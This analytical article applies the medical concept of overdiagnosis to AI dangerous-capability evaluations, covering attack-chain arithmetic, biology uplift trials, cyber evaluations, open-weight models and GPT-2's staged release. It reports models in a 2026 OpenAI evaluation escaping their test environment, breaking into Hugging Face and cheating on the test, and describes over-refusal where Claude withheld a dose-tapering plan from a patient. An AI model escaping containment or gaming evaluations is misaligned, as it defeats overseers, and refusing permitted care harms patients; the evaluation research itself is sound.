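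Evaluators also need to describe the world without the model. If that world contains a rival's equally capable model, attackers can switch to it, so each model has zero marginal harm. Both developers could then conclude that their restrictions were pointless and lift them, enabling attacks that would not have happened if neither model existed. Evaluators can avoid this by judging the two models as a pair, comparing a world that has both with a world that has neither.

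"Zero" refers only to the kind of harm the threshold was written to prevent. Almost any popular model will help someone commit petty fraud, but that is irrelevant to a threshold meant to prevent thousands of deaths. Marginal harm is also counted without subtracting the harm that a model prevents. If hospitals use the same model to repair their servers, that is a good reason to keep it available, but subtracting that benefit would bring back the balance-based definition.

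The definition also describes an outcome rather than a risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that risk usually combines an event's likelihood and severity, and that developers commonly use capability as a stand-in for risk. A capability with a one-in-twenty chance of causing a catastrophe carries a serious risk, yet it would count as overdiagnosed in the nineteen cases out of twenty where no catastrophe occurs.

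Bulliard and Chiolero note that the longer before symptoms a screening test finds a disease, the greater the potential for overdiagnosis. AI developers deliberately test early. The Google DeepMind paper describes safety buffers, which trigger a warning while a model is still some distance below the threshold. Such a warning resembles a diagnosis of "prediabetes". It may be accurate, but it becomes a false positive if someone reports it as the capability itself.

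### Five invented cases

| Case | Do evaluators report the capability? | Does the model have it? | Marginal harm without the restriction | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test answers leaked into training data | Yes | No | None from this capability | False positive |
| Threshold that any textbook would pass | Yes | Yes | None | Overdiagnosis by overdefinition |
| Real ability that nobody can turn into damage | Yes | Yes | None | Overdiagnosis by overdetection |
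| Dangerous ability, whole field blocked | Yes | Yes | Some | Correct finding, overtreatment |
| Tests that could not rule the ability out | No | Unknown | Unknown | No diagnosis |

**Leaked answers.** Suppose the model that scored 55 on the hundred virology questions had been trained on those questions and their answers. The evaluators write a hundred new questions of the same difficulty, and the score falls to 18, well below the virologists' 40. The new questions expose the false positive much as a biopsy would. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines a similar failure in a system that is tested on whether it can tell if a film review is favourable. The system identifies the film and looks up its average rating online, which often gives the right answer without any understanding of the review.

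**The textbook threshold.** Suppose a developer sets its biological threshold at being able to explain how a dangerous virus spreads and which organs it attacks. The model can do this, but a medical textbook contains the same information. Luca Righetti describes a real dispute of this kind in a 2024 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Some people were alarmed that AI models scored among the top 1% of Biology Olympiad entrants, and others replied that the test only measured facts anyone could have Googled.

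A very dangerous model would also exceed a threshold that is set too low, just as a lower cutoff for high blood pressure still includes the patients at greatest risk. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* similarly argues that a model that maxes out biology benchmarks isn't necessarily dangerous, but that its developer then needs another way to show it is safe. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends working out the threat first and designing the evaluation from it, which should make overly low thresholds less common.

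Commercial incentives probably do less to widen the criteria in AI than in medicine. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Moynihan, Henry and Moons, 2014) reports that panels with heavy conflicts of interest often change disease definitions, typically without assessing the harm of overdiagnosis. By contrast, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that AI companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. A company might still like having its product thought dangerously powerful, but a positive finding usually has some downside for the company.

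Suppose a model can take over a particular pump controller, and evaluators confirm this on real equipment. The threshold this crosses is sensible, because someone who could take over controllers of this kind might flood a town. But the only plants that still use this controller have no network connection, and an intruder who got inside could do as much damage with a spanner. The developer retires the model before anyone uses this ability to do harm. Someone would have had to study the plants to learn that the ability was harmless, because more testing of the model would not have revealed it.

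*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, illustrates this by comparing a harmful outcome to a gate at some height, and an actor's money, skills and equipment to a ladder. A model can add real rungs to a ladder that still doesn't reach the gate. The same model might help a well-equipped state reach the gate while a novice remains far below it.

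Suppose an evaluation correctly finds that a model could help someone make a pathogen more contagious, and someone would have used it for that. The developer responds by blocking every question about biology. This stops the dangerous requests, but it also blocks harmless ones, such as a nursing student's question about vaccines. Blocking the harmless questions is overtreatment if a narrower filter would have prevented the same harm. The broad block may have been necessary if attackers could get past a narrower filter by splitting their request into innocent-looking questions.

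A developer may also restrict a model when its tests neither demonstrate an ability nor rule it out. This can easily happen because current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections while unsure whether the model had reached the threshold for them. In *Death Sentences*, the philosopher Stephen John compares a doctor's diagnosis to a judge's verdict. By extension, this developer is like a judge who holds a suspect in custody before the trial. If the model turns out to lack the ability, the restriction may have been useless, but the developer made no false diagnosis because it never concluded that the model had the ability.

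### Errors about a model and errors about a request

AI developers usually use "false positive" to mean that a filter has flagged something harmless. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), for example, counts a false positive whenever a safety predictor flags a record that contains no risk. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, focuses on the opposite error with its "false-safe rate", which is how often an automated judge passes a response that breaks the rules. Neither number measures whether a model has a dangerous capability.

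Suppose a filter checks a million requests, of which 1,000 ask for help with a restricted topic. It blocks 950 of these and 1% of the rest, which makes 9,990 safeguard false positives. The developer then improves the filter until it has no false positives. If the capability was overdiagnosed, the 950 remaining blocks prevent no marginal harm either, although they are recorded as successes. A filter with many false positives can still protect people from a real danger.

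Some of this work borrows the language of medical screening. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a program that checks chatbot conversations for psychological danger. The program flags a crisis in 14% of conversation turns, compared with 12% in reference labels corrected by psychologists. It catches 92% of the crises. By these figures, about a fifth of its alarms are false, which the paper calls "the safe direction for a screen". That is reasonable if an alarm only brings in a person to read the conversation, but less so if it cuts off help.

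*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests what happens when models withhold help, and appears to make the most explicit comparison so far between AI safeguards and medicine. Gringras, a physician, borrows the term "iatrogenic harm", meaning injury caused by medical care. In one scenario, a patient has ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if a heavy user stops abruptly, and the psychiatrist who prescribed it has retired. Claude Opus 4.6 refused all ten times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but provided a full plan all ten times when the same facts came from a psychiatrist.

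The benchmark tests six models on sixty scenarios. Twenty-two of the scenarios could also be written as a doctor's question, and on these, five models withheld more from patients than from doctors, by an average of 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The sixth model, GPT-5.2, couldn't be compared because a filter removed a third of its answers to doctors and none to patients, apparently because it misclassified dense drug terminology as dangerous. Gringras wrote the scenarios to provoke conflict between safety training and good care, so the results don't show how often such withholding happens in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, did the main scoring, including of its own answers, though two physicians checked a sample of 100.

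Iatrogenic harm includes both the harm of removing an overdiagnosed tumour and a surgeon's slip during an operation that the patient needed. Gringras's study is about safeguards, which correspond to treatment in this analogy. It doesn't examine whether any capability evaluation justified them.

### Capability and dangerous behaviour

Burden's 2024 paper expressed an early concern similar to overdiagnosis, though without the medical comparison. It argues that research on "dangerous capabilities" often conflates having an ability with behaving dangerously. Burden regards writing malware as one application of a general ability to program, which defenders can use too. Having an ability also doesn't show how likely its owner is to use it. Most people could do serious harm but don't, because of social norms and incentives. Burden would rather evaluators look for the circumstances and incentives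 that predictably lead to dangerous behaviour.

The comparison with people is only partly reassuring. A widely available model offers the same abilities to all its users, including the few who want to do harm, whereas those few can't borrow the abilities of other people. So when the concern is misuse, the intentions of the worst users matter more than the model's own tendencies. Burden also isn't asking for fewer warnings. In the same paper, he argues that finding nothing in adversarial testing proves little, and that a fixation on "dangerous" abilities could lead evaluators to overlook harm from ordinary ones, such as when a medical system treats some groups of patients badly.

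Later work has kept the capability tests but tried to interpret positive results more carefully. The Singapore Consensus calls for separate assessments of capability and propensity, which is a system's tendency to use an ability. Musheno's guide for CSIS calls a capability dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By that standard, the ability to recite a textbook is not a dangerous capability, so flagging it as one would be a false positive.

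Righetti's post points out that a model can pass the tests without being dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe. Righetti proposes a much harder test, in which non-experts would get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus. Half would have an AI mentor and half would have only the internet. This would be far better evidence than a set of questions, but it would still measure uplift, which here means how much the model helps amateurs make a virus, and not whether anyone would use one to do harm.

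*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Righetti's assumption that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous with the view of Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety. If governments required that evidence, many models would be restricted because their tests were inconclusive. There would be fewer overdiagnoses, but only because developers would no longer need to diagnose a dangerous capability before restricting a model.

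Burden's point that an ability is weak evidence of its use also looks less reassuring after an incident in 2026. According to the CSIS guide, OpenAI disclosed in July that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The damage happened during testing and without a malicious user, so the period in the definition has to start when the developer first runs the model, which may be months before the public can use it.

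## Why might a capability that is really present never cause harm?

A capability causes harm only if someone wants to misuse it or the model acts harmfully without being asked. An attacker also needs whatever skills, money and materials the model doesn't supply, and the model has to help them more than a search engine or textbook would. The defences in the way have to fail too. If one of these conditions is missing for as long as the model is in use, the finding is an overdiagnosis, even if evaluators measured the capability perfectly.

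Researchers who study biological attacks have reasoned this way since before modern chatbots. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) describe a chain of steps that a person must complete to get from intent to a biological event. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds a baseline, the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, and measures uplift against it.

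### An invented chain

Suppose someone has decided to carry out an attack. They have to settle on a workable plan (a chance of 0.9), solve a hard technical problem (0.2), obtain and handle the necessary materials (0.1), and get past the defences (0.5). Each number is the chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance of the whole attack succeeding is their product:

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.009, or 0.9%.

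A new model is very good at the technical problem and raises that chance from 0.2 to 0.8. The total quadruples to 3.6%, but most attempts still fail because the materials are as hard to obtain as before. How much the model adds depends on the rest of the chain, as the table shows.

| Circumstances | Without the model | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.9% | 3.6% | 2.7 points |
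| Nobody can obtain the materials | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A search engine already solves the technical problem equally well | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0 |
| Defences stop 95% of attacks instead of half | 0.09% | 0.36% | 0.27 points |
| Materials become easier to obtain (0.5 instead of 0.1) | 4.5% | 18% | 13.5 points |

The model has the same ability in every row and would get the same score on a test of it. The ability adds no harm when nobody can obtain the materials or when a search engine works just as well. When the materials become easier to obtain, the ability adds five times as much risk as it did at first.

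The number of attempts matters as much as the gain per attempt. If one person tries, there is a 97.3% chance that the model makes no difference to the outcome. If ten people try independently, the chance that it makes no difference to any of them is 0.973¹⁰, or about 76%. With a hundred people it is about 6%. In general, if the model adds *g* to each person's chance of success and never turns a success into a failure, the chance that it adds no successful attack in *n* independent attempts is *(1 − g)ⁿ*. Flagging the same ability would therefore probably be an overdiagnosis if there were ten serious attempts, but the ability would almost certainly do harm if there were several hundred.

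A model can also affect the number of attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success. A model that didn't improve attackers' chance of success could still increase harm by letting each of them attack a hundred targets instead of one.

### Where the multiplication misleads

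Anterola and colleagues argue that in biology, a very large gain at the steps that depend on information may barely raise the overall chance of success while the physical steps remain very unlikely to succeed. This is the best general reason to expect some correctly detected abilities to be harmless. But calculating the chance this way can make an attack look harder than it is.

This calculation can leave out alternative routes. If an attacker has two independent ways to obtain the materials, each with a 0.1 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.19. That nearly doubles the overall chance of success, from 0.9% to 1.7% without the model and from 3.6% to 6.8% with it. An evaluator who studies only one route will underestimate the danger.

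Skill also carries over from one step to the next. Suppose half of all attackers are competent and have an 80% chance of completing each of two steps, while the other half have no chance at either. The overall chance of completing both steps is 32%, because the competent half succeeds 64% of the time. Multiplying the average chance at each step, 40%, would give only 16%. Anterola and colleagues handle this by estimating the chances separately for each type of attacker.

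Recording each step of a cyberattack as a success or a failure can also hide the benefit of AI help. Some early steps, such as gathering information about the target, can hardly fail, but an attacker can do them well or badly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that AI help with such a step would not raise its chance of success, which is already 100%. The benefit would appear later, for example when a better-prepared attacker evades antivirus software, and the calculation misses it unless someone adjusts the estimate for that later step.

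An AI model might also remove a step altogether. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, the likely perpetrator of a biological attack is someone with a lot of resources, even though far more people have few. As the number of necessary steps falls, people with few resources can quickly become the likelier source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert has an 80% chance of completing each step, a novice has a 20% chance, and novices outnumber experts by a thousand to one. If the attack takes six steps, a successful attacker is about four times as likely to be an expert as a novice. If it takes three, the attacker is about sixteen times as likely to be a novice as an expert. A judgement that novices can't do much with an ability may therefore stop being true when some other tool reduces the number of steps.

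### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Nobody has good measurements for most steps in a biological chain, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of one in a real laboratory. The trial resembles the one that Luca Righetti, a co-author, proposed in 2024. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI.

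Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. They had a fully equipped laboratory and had to pick the right materials from a list of those available. Those judging the results did not know who had used AI.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. None of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone who had enrolled.

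Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with AI than without it had got that far. AI seems to have helped people start and keep going, even if it didn't help more of them finish.

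One of the models available to participants, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. In the laboratory, the models could give participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing DNA. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment. During the trial, the people using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

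### What the trial leaves open

The trial was too small to show that the models' biological abilities were harmless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that, at the low rate they observed without AI, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

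The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors warns that trials like this may underestimate what the same models could do in practice, because users get better with time and other people build tools around the models. According to the post, the trial also covered only one threat, novices doing laboratory work. It did not test whether AI helps a team of experts design something new, which would require a much harder study.

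Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. The results therefore can't be used to estimate an attacker's chance of success, which could be higher or lower than the participants'. They do show that models with excellent scores on virology questions did not give untrained people a large advantage in the laboratory.

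The trial's results apply to the models of mid-2025. According to METR, developers launched four frontier models during the trial, and participants could use the newest ones only in its last days or weeks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be appropriate as a worst-case estimate. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so there is no comparable evidence for the systems that developers are flagging now.

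### How much a bigger gain would matter

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. They were 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The virologists, who knew the work well, overestimated both the novices and the models by the most, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

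The survey also asked about harm, in the form of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate of the risk fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents then estimated the risk if a future trial found larger effects. The median was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did.

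The forecasters therefore thought that a fivefold increase in novices' success would slightly more than double the risk. Their three estimates lie close to a straight line, and extending that line to zero success gives a risk of about 0.2%. If that is right, most of the risk when novices rarely succeed comes from something other than novices with chatbots. Other sources could include experts, governments and laboratory accidents, which Parry and colleagues counted as human-caused. The forecasters were guessing about an event without close precedents, and they had just been wrong about the trial. Still, their estimates suggest they expected the other barriers to remain even if AI made people much better at laboratory work.

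The same forecasters expected about 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts are a weak reason for reassurance. Parry and colleagues note that models' scores on written tests have been rising faster than most forecasters expected, and laboratory performance might do the same.

### Large gains on a screen

Another study from February 2026 did find a large uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers rose to about three and a half times its original level. Novices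 with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests with expert scores.

Zhang and colleagues used models from about the same period as the laboratory trial, including some of the same ones, so better models probably don't explain the larger gain. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation, since Zhang's participants never had to handle a cell or a pipette. The study doesn't show whether the gain would carry over to a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues also mention smaller trials in which Anthropic tested Claude models on planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those trials showed notable uplift and contributed to the stricter protections on Claude Opus 4, but they also tested planning rather than physical work.

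One of Zhang's tests gave a different result, which illustrates how a real ability can add nothing to what a person already has. On a long virology problem, novices with AI scored 0.53 and those without it scored 0.58, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect this happened because everyone had received the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, part of the models' usual advantage comes from finding the right source, and it disappears when a person already has that source. The evidence is limited because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this test and some models refused to answer.

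The gap between passing a test and being useful also appears in software. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software: the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. Tests can also understate what models can do. Kirgis and colleagues examined detailed records of an airline customer-service test and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led it to understate the models' reliability by nearly 50%.

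Anthropic found a similar gap in the wording of one of its biological thresholds, which a model crosses if it can "significantly help" capable teams make weapons far more destructive than any past catastrophe. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that many models already give significant help if those words are taken literally. It said that this reading didn't match the risks it was concerned about, and concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. Flagging the model on a literal reading would be a good candidate for overdefinition, because the ability was real but, by Anthropic's own account, did not bring the danger the threshold was meant to cover.

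### The evidence from cyberattacks

In computer security, the kinds of abilities that evaluators look for have already been used against real systems. Criminals and state-associated groups are using AI tools to assist in cyberattacks, according to AI companies' security analyses cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing also broke into Hugging Face.

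The companies' analyses establish that attackers find the tools worth using, which no one has shown for biological weapons. But they don't establish how many attacks would have failed without the tools, so they are weaker evidence of marginal harm than they may seem.

The harm from the break-in at Hugging Face is easier to attribute to the ability itself, because no human attacker was waiting to do the same thing by other means. The damage fell far short of what OpenAI's framework calls severe, so strictly speaking the ability has not yet caused the harm the framework was written to prevent. But after the break-in, an evaluator could no longer argue that such an ability would have effects outside the laboratory only if a criminal got hold of it.

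There has been no comparable incident in biology so far. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added biological safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests were inconclusive, not because of an attack.

### Why biology and cybersecurity differ

Whether a capability causes harm depends partly on how many people attempt the crime it would help with. In the United States alone, the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the worldwide damage from cybercrime, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They put the rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. If each FBI complaint stands for at least one attempt, a model that raised each attempt's chance of success by one in 100,000 would almost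 certainly have caused some additional crimes. If there were only a handful of attempts, the same gain would probably never matter.

Most of a cyberattack also involves no physical steps. An attacker's code runs on the same kind of machine the model wrote it on, so the model can help with nearly every step and carry out some itself. An attacker who fails probably loses little and may be able to try again within minutes. In the laboratory trial, participants could also try as often as they liked, but growing cells took days, and a mistake could mean starting over.

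For the same reason, a cyber evaluation can come much closer to the real activity. Evaluators have built practice networks in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack. These networks only approximate a real company's network, as Anterola and colleagues point out, but they test the whole chain. Many biological evaluations consist of questions about a few of the steps, so they can much more easily detect a real capability that never causes harm.

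Defences reduce the added risk somewhat, since defenders can use AI too. Anterola and colleagues give a central estimate of about $68 billion for the additional damage a highly capable cyber model would do each year if anyone could use it over the internet. If defensive AI cancelled all of the additional damage from the most common types of attack, about $18 billion would remain. They chose many of the inputs themselves and stress that the numbers are illustrative. Still, the calculation shows that a defence can work against most attacks and leave a lot of additional harm.

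Biology may become more like cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues review systems that design experiments, guide people through laboratory work, or combine AI with robots. None has been shown to produce a weapon from start to finish, but each could turn a step that needs hands-on skill into one that needs only information. Anterola and colleagues therefore call the protection that the remaining physical steps provide "a monitored, time-limited assumption". An ability that evaluators flag today might be harmless only because a laboratory is still hard to run, and a model with public weights could still be in use when that changes.

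## Can anyone show that a flagged AI capability was harmless?

Suppose a developer finds a dangerous ability in a model and restricts it, and a year passes without harm. Either the restriction prevented the harm, or there was nothing to prevent. The year would have been the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from it which is true. Doctors have the same problem with a patient who stays well after surgery.

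The better a safeguard works, the less a developer can learn from a year without serious attacks about whether the safeguard was needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability would lead to an average of ten serious attacks a year if nobody restricted it. A perfect safeguard would stop them all, so there would be no attacks whether or not the capability was dangerous. A safeguard that stopped 80% would let through two a year on average. If attacks happen independently, the chance of a year with none would then be only about 14%, so such a year would be fairly good evidence that the capability was less dangerous than the developer feared.

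Medical researchers study overdiagnosis by using untreated patients and randomised trials. A similar trial of a model's release would be hard to run. If half of all countries got the unrestricted version, attackers there could still target the other half, where people would soon get access through copies or borrowed accounts. Uplift trials randomise access to a model, but they don't measure harm. The remaining source of evidence is cases in which a capability became available without effective safeguards anyway.

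### Open-weight models as a comparison group

Open-weight models provide such cases. Anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, and they tend to match the leading closed models after some months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

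In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models of February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI concluded that the open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers tried again. A later estimate, from October 2026, on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

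Researchers could use these lags as a natural experiment. After a developer restricts a closed model, an open model with the same ability appears about half a year later, and researchers could then check whether the feared attacks increase. An increase caused by the open model would show that the ability was not harmless, while no change would only suggest that it was harmless. But nobody appears to have published a count of the attacks that followed the release of GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro.

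The available reports are closer to anecdotes. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its restrictions. A Lawfare article describes a low-skilled attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to find weaknesses, write attack code and harvest data, and argues that he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a local machine. That is plausible but hypothetical. Epoch AI also lists an experiment in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on users who had not yet received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. This is much better evidence of a real ability, but it doesn't show that criminals have done the same.

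### Why a quiet release might mislead

Even a careful count could miss much of the misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic can look for such operations because it controls access to Claude. Nobody can do the same for an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer, and a stolen database doesn't show which model was used to steal it. Misuse is therefore hardest to observe in unrestricted models, where it would be most informative.

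Defences may also improve between the two releases. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If they use those months to fix the weaknesses that attackers would have exploited, the open model may do no harm because the closed one was restricted first. The comparison can therefore show only what happens when an ability spreads after a delay, not what would have happened without one.

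The open model can also strengthen defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The number of attacks after an open release depends on how much the model helps each side, so it could stay steady even as attackers became more capable, if defences improved enough to compensate.

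It is also hard to say when two models have the same ability. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February on AISI's short tasks, but only one from November on the network attack. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American test, another open-weight model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. AISI cautions that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. A year without serious harm from a weaker model would be little evidence that those jumps were harmless.

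AISI also warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other kinds of ability. This matters most for biology, where people would expect a year without an attack anyway. A lack of biological attacks after an open release would be weak evidence that the model's biological abilities were harmless, and no evidence about its hacking abilities.

### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 has a longer record than any of these models. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that the language model could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use the model to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam, phishing and abusive social media posts. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and promised to discuss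 its strategy again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

During those nine months, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse on websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that people had discussed misusing GPT-2, but that the discussion had declined by mid-May and those involved showed little technical understanding. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but no code or documentation for either.

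The full release removed the restriction, so people could observe what the unrestricted model did, much as the Japanese doctors could watch the babies whose tumours they left alone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that OpenAI's monitoring had found fewer experiments with misuse since the initial burst of interest in 2019, and no successful deployments. It also reports that professional threat analysts had seen no discernible change in operations by well-resourced groups, such as state-sponsored hackers, that might have gained from language models.

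This evidence has gaps, because OpenAI was assessing its own decision and acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Solaiman and colleagues note that state-sponsored groups are hard to observe and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The delay might also have given people time to prepare, though it probably didn't help much. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but said this wasn't accurate enough to use alone. Students at Brown University had already published a similar model, so the delay didn't prevent others from getting the capability.

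Whether GPT-2 was overdiagnosed also depends on what OpenAI claimed to have found. A claim that GPT-2 could write believable text would have been correct, since people in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. But a claim that it could cheaply run a spam or disinformation campaign may have been a false positive. Solaiman and colleagues report that getting consistently convincing messages out of the model still took a lot of human supervision. OpenAI had set no formal threshold, so nobody can say which claim the restriction was based on.

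Some of the feared uses arrived later. Google reports that state-backed groups were using language models in late 2025 to produce phishing lures rapidly. They had much better models by then, so this supports OpenAI's forecast about the technology but does not show that GPT-2 did any harm. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, on how easy it is to be right about the future but wrong about the timing. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. GPT-2's published weights will therefore give attackers very little they couldn't get elsewhere, however long the weights remain available.

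GPT-2 is a good candidate for overdiagnosis if its flagged ability counts as real. But it is only one model, and spam and fake news are far less severe than the harms that today's thresholds cover. So this case can't show how often developers flag harmless abilities now.

### What zero catastrophes would prove

Even if developers had flagged 20 models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and none had caused one, this wouldn't settle whether the abilities were harmless. If each model independently had a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of the 20 would cause one is *(1 − p)²⁰*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, we can't rule out that each model had a chance as high as 14%. Lowering this upper bound to 1% would take about 300 such models without a catastrophe.

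If those 20 models were all unrestricted, a risk of at most 14% would mean that at least 86% of such models are harmless in the long run, so most of the findings would be overdiagnoses. But no sensible developer would accept a 14% risk of catastrophe. With no events recorded, evaluators could therefore conclude that overdiagnosis was common long before they could conclude that the models were safe to release.

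The calculation also understates the possible risk. If the developers restricted all 20 models, it bounds only the risk from restricted models, not what they would have done without the restrictions. If only five were unrestricted, the upper bound for an unrestricted model is 45%. The models aren't independent either, because they share training methods, attackers and defences. One lucky circumstance, such as a shortage of some material, could therefore keep them all harmless.

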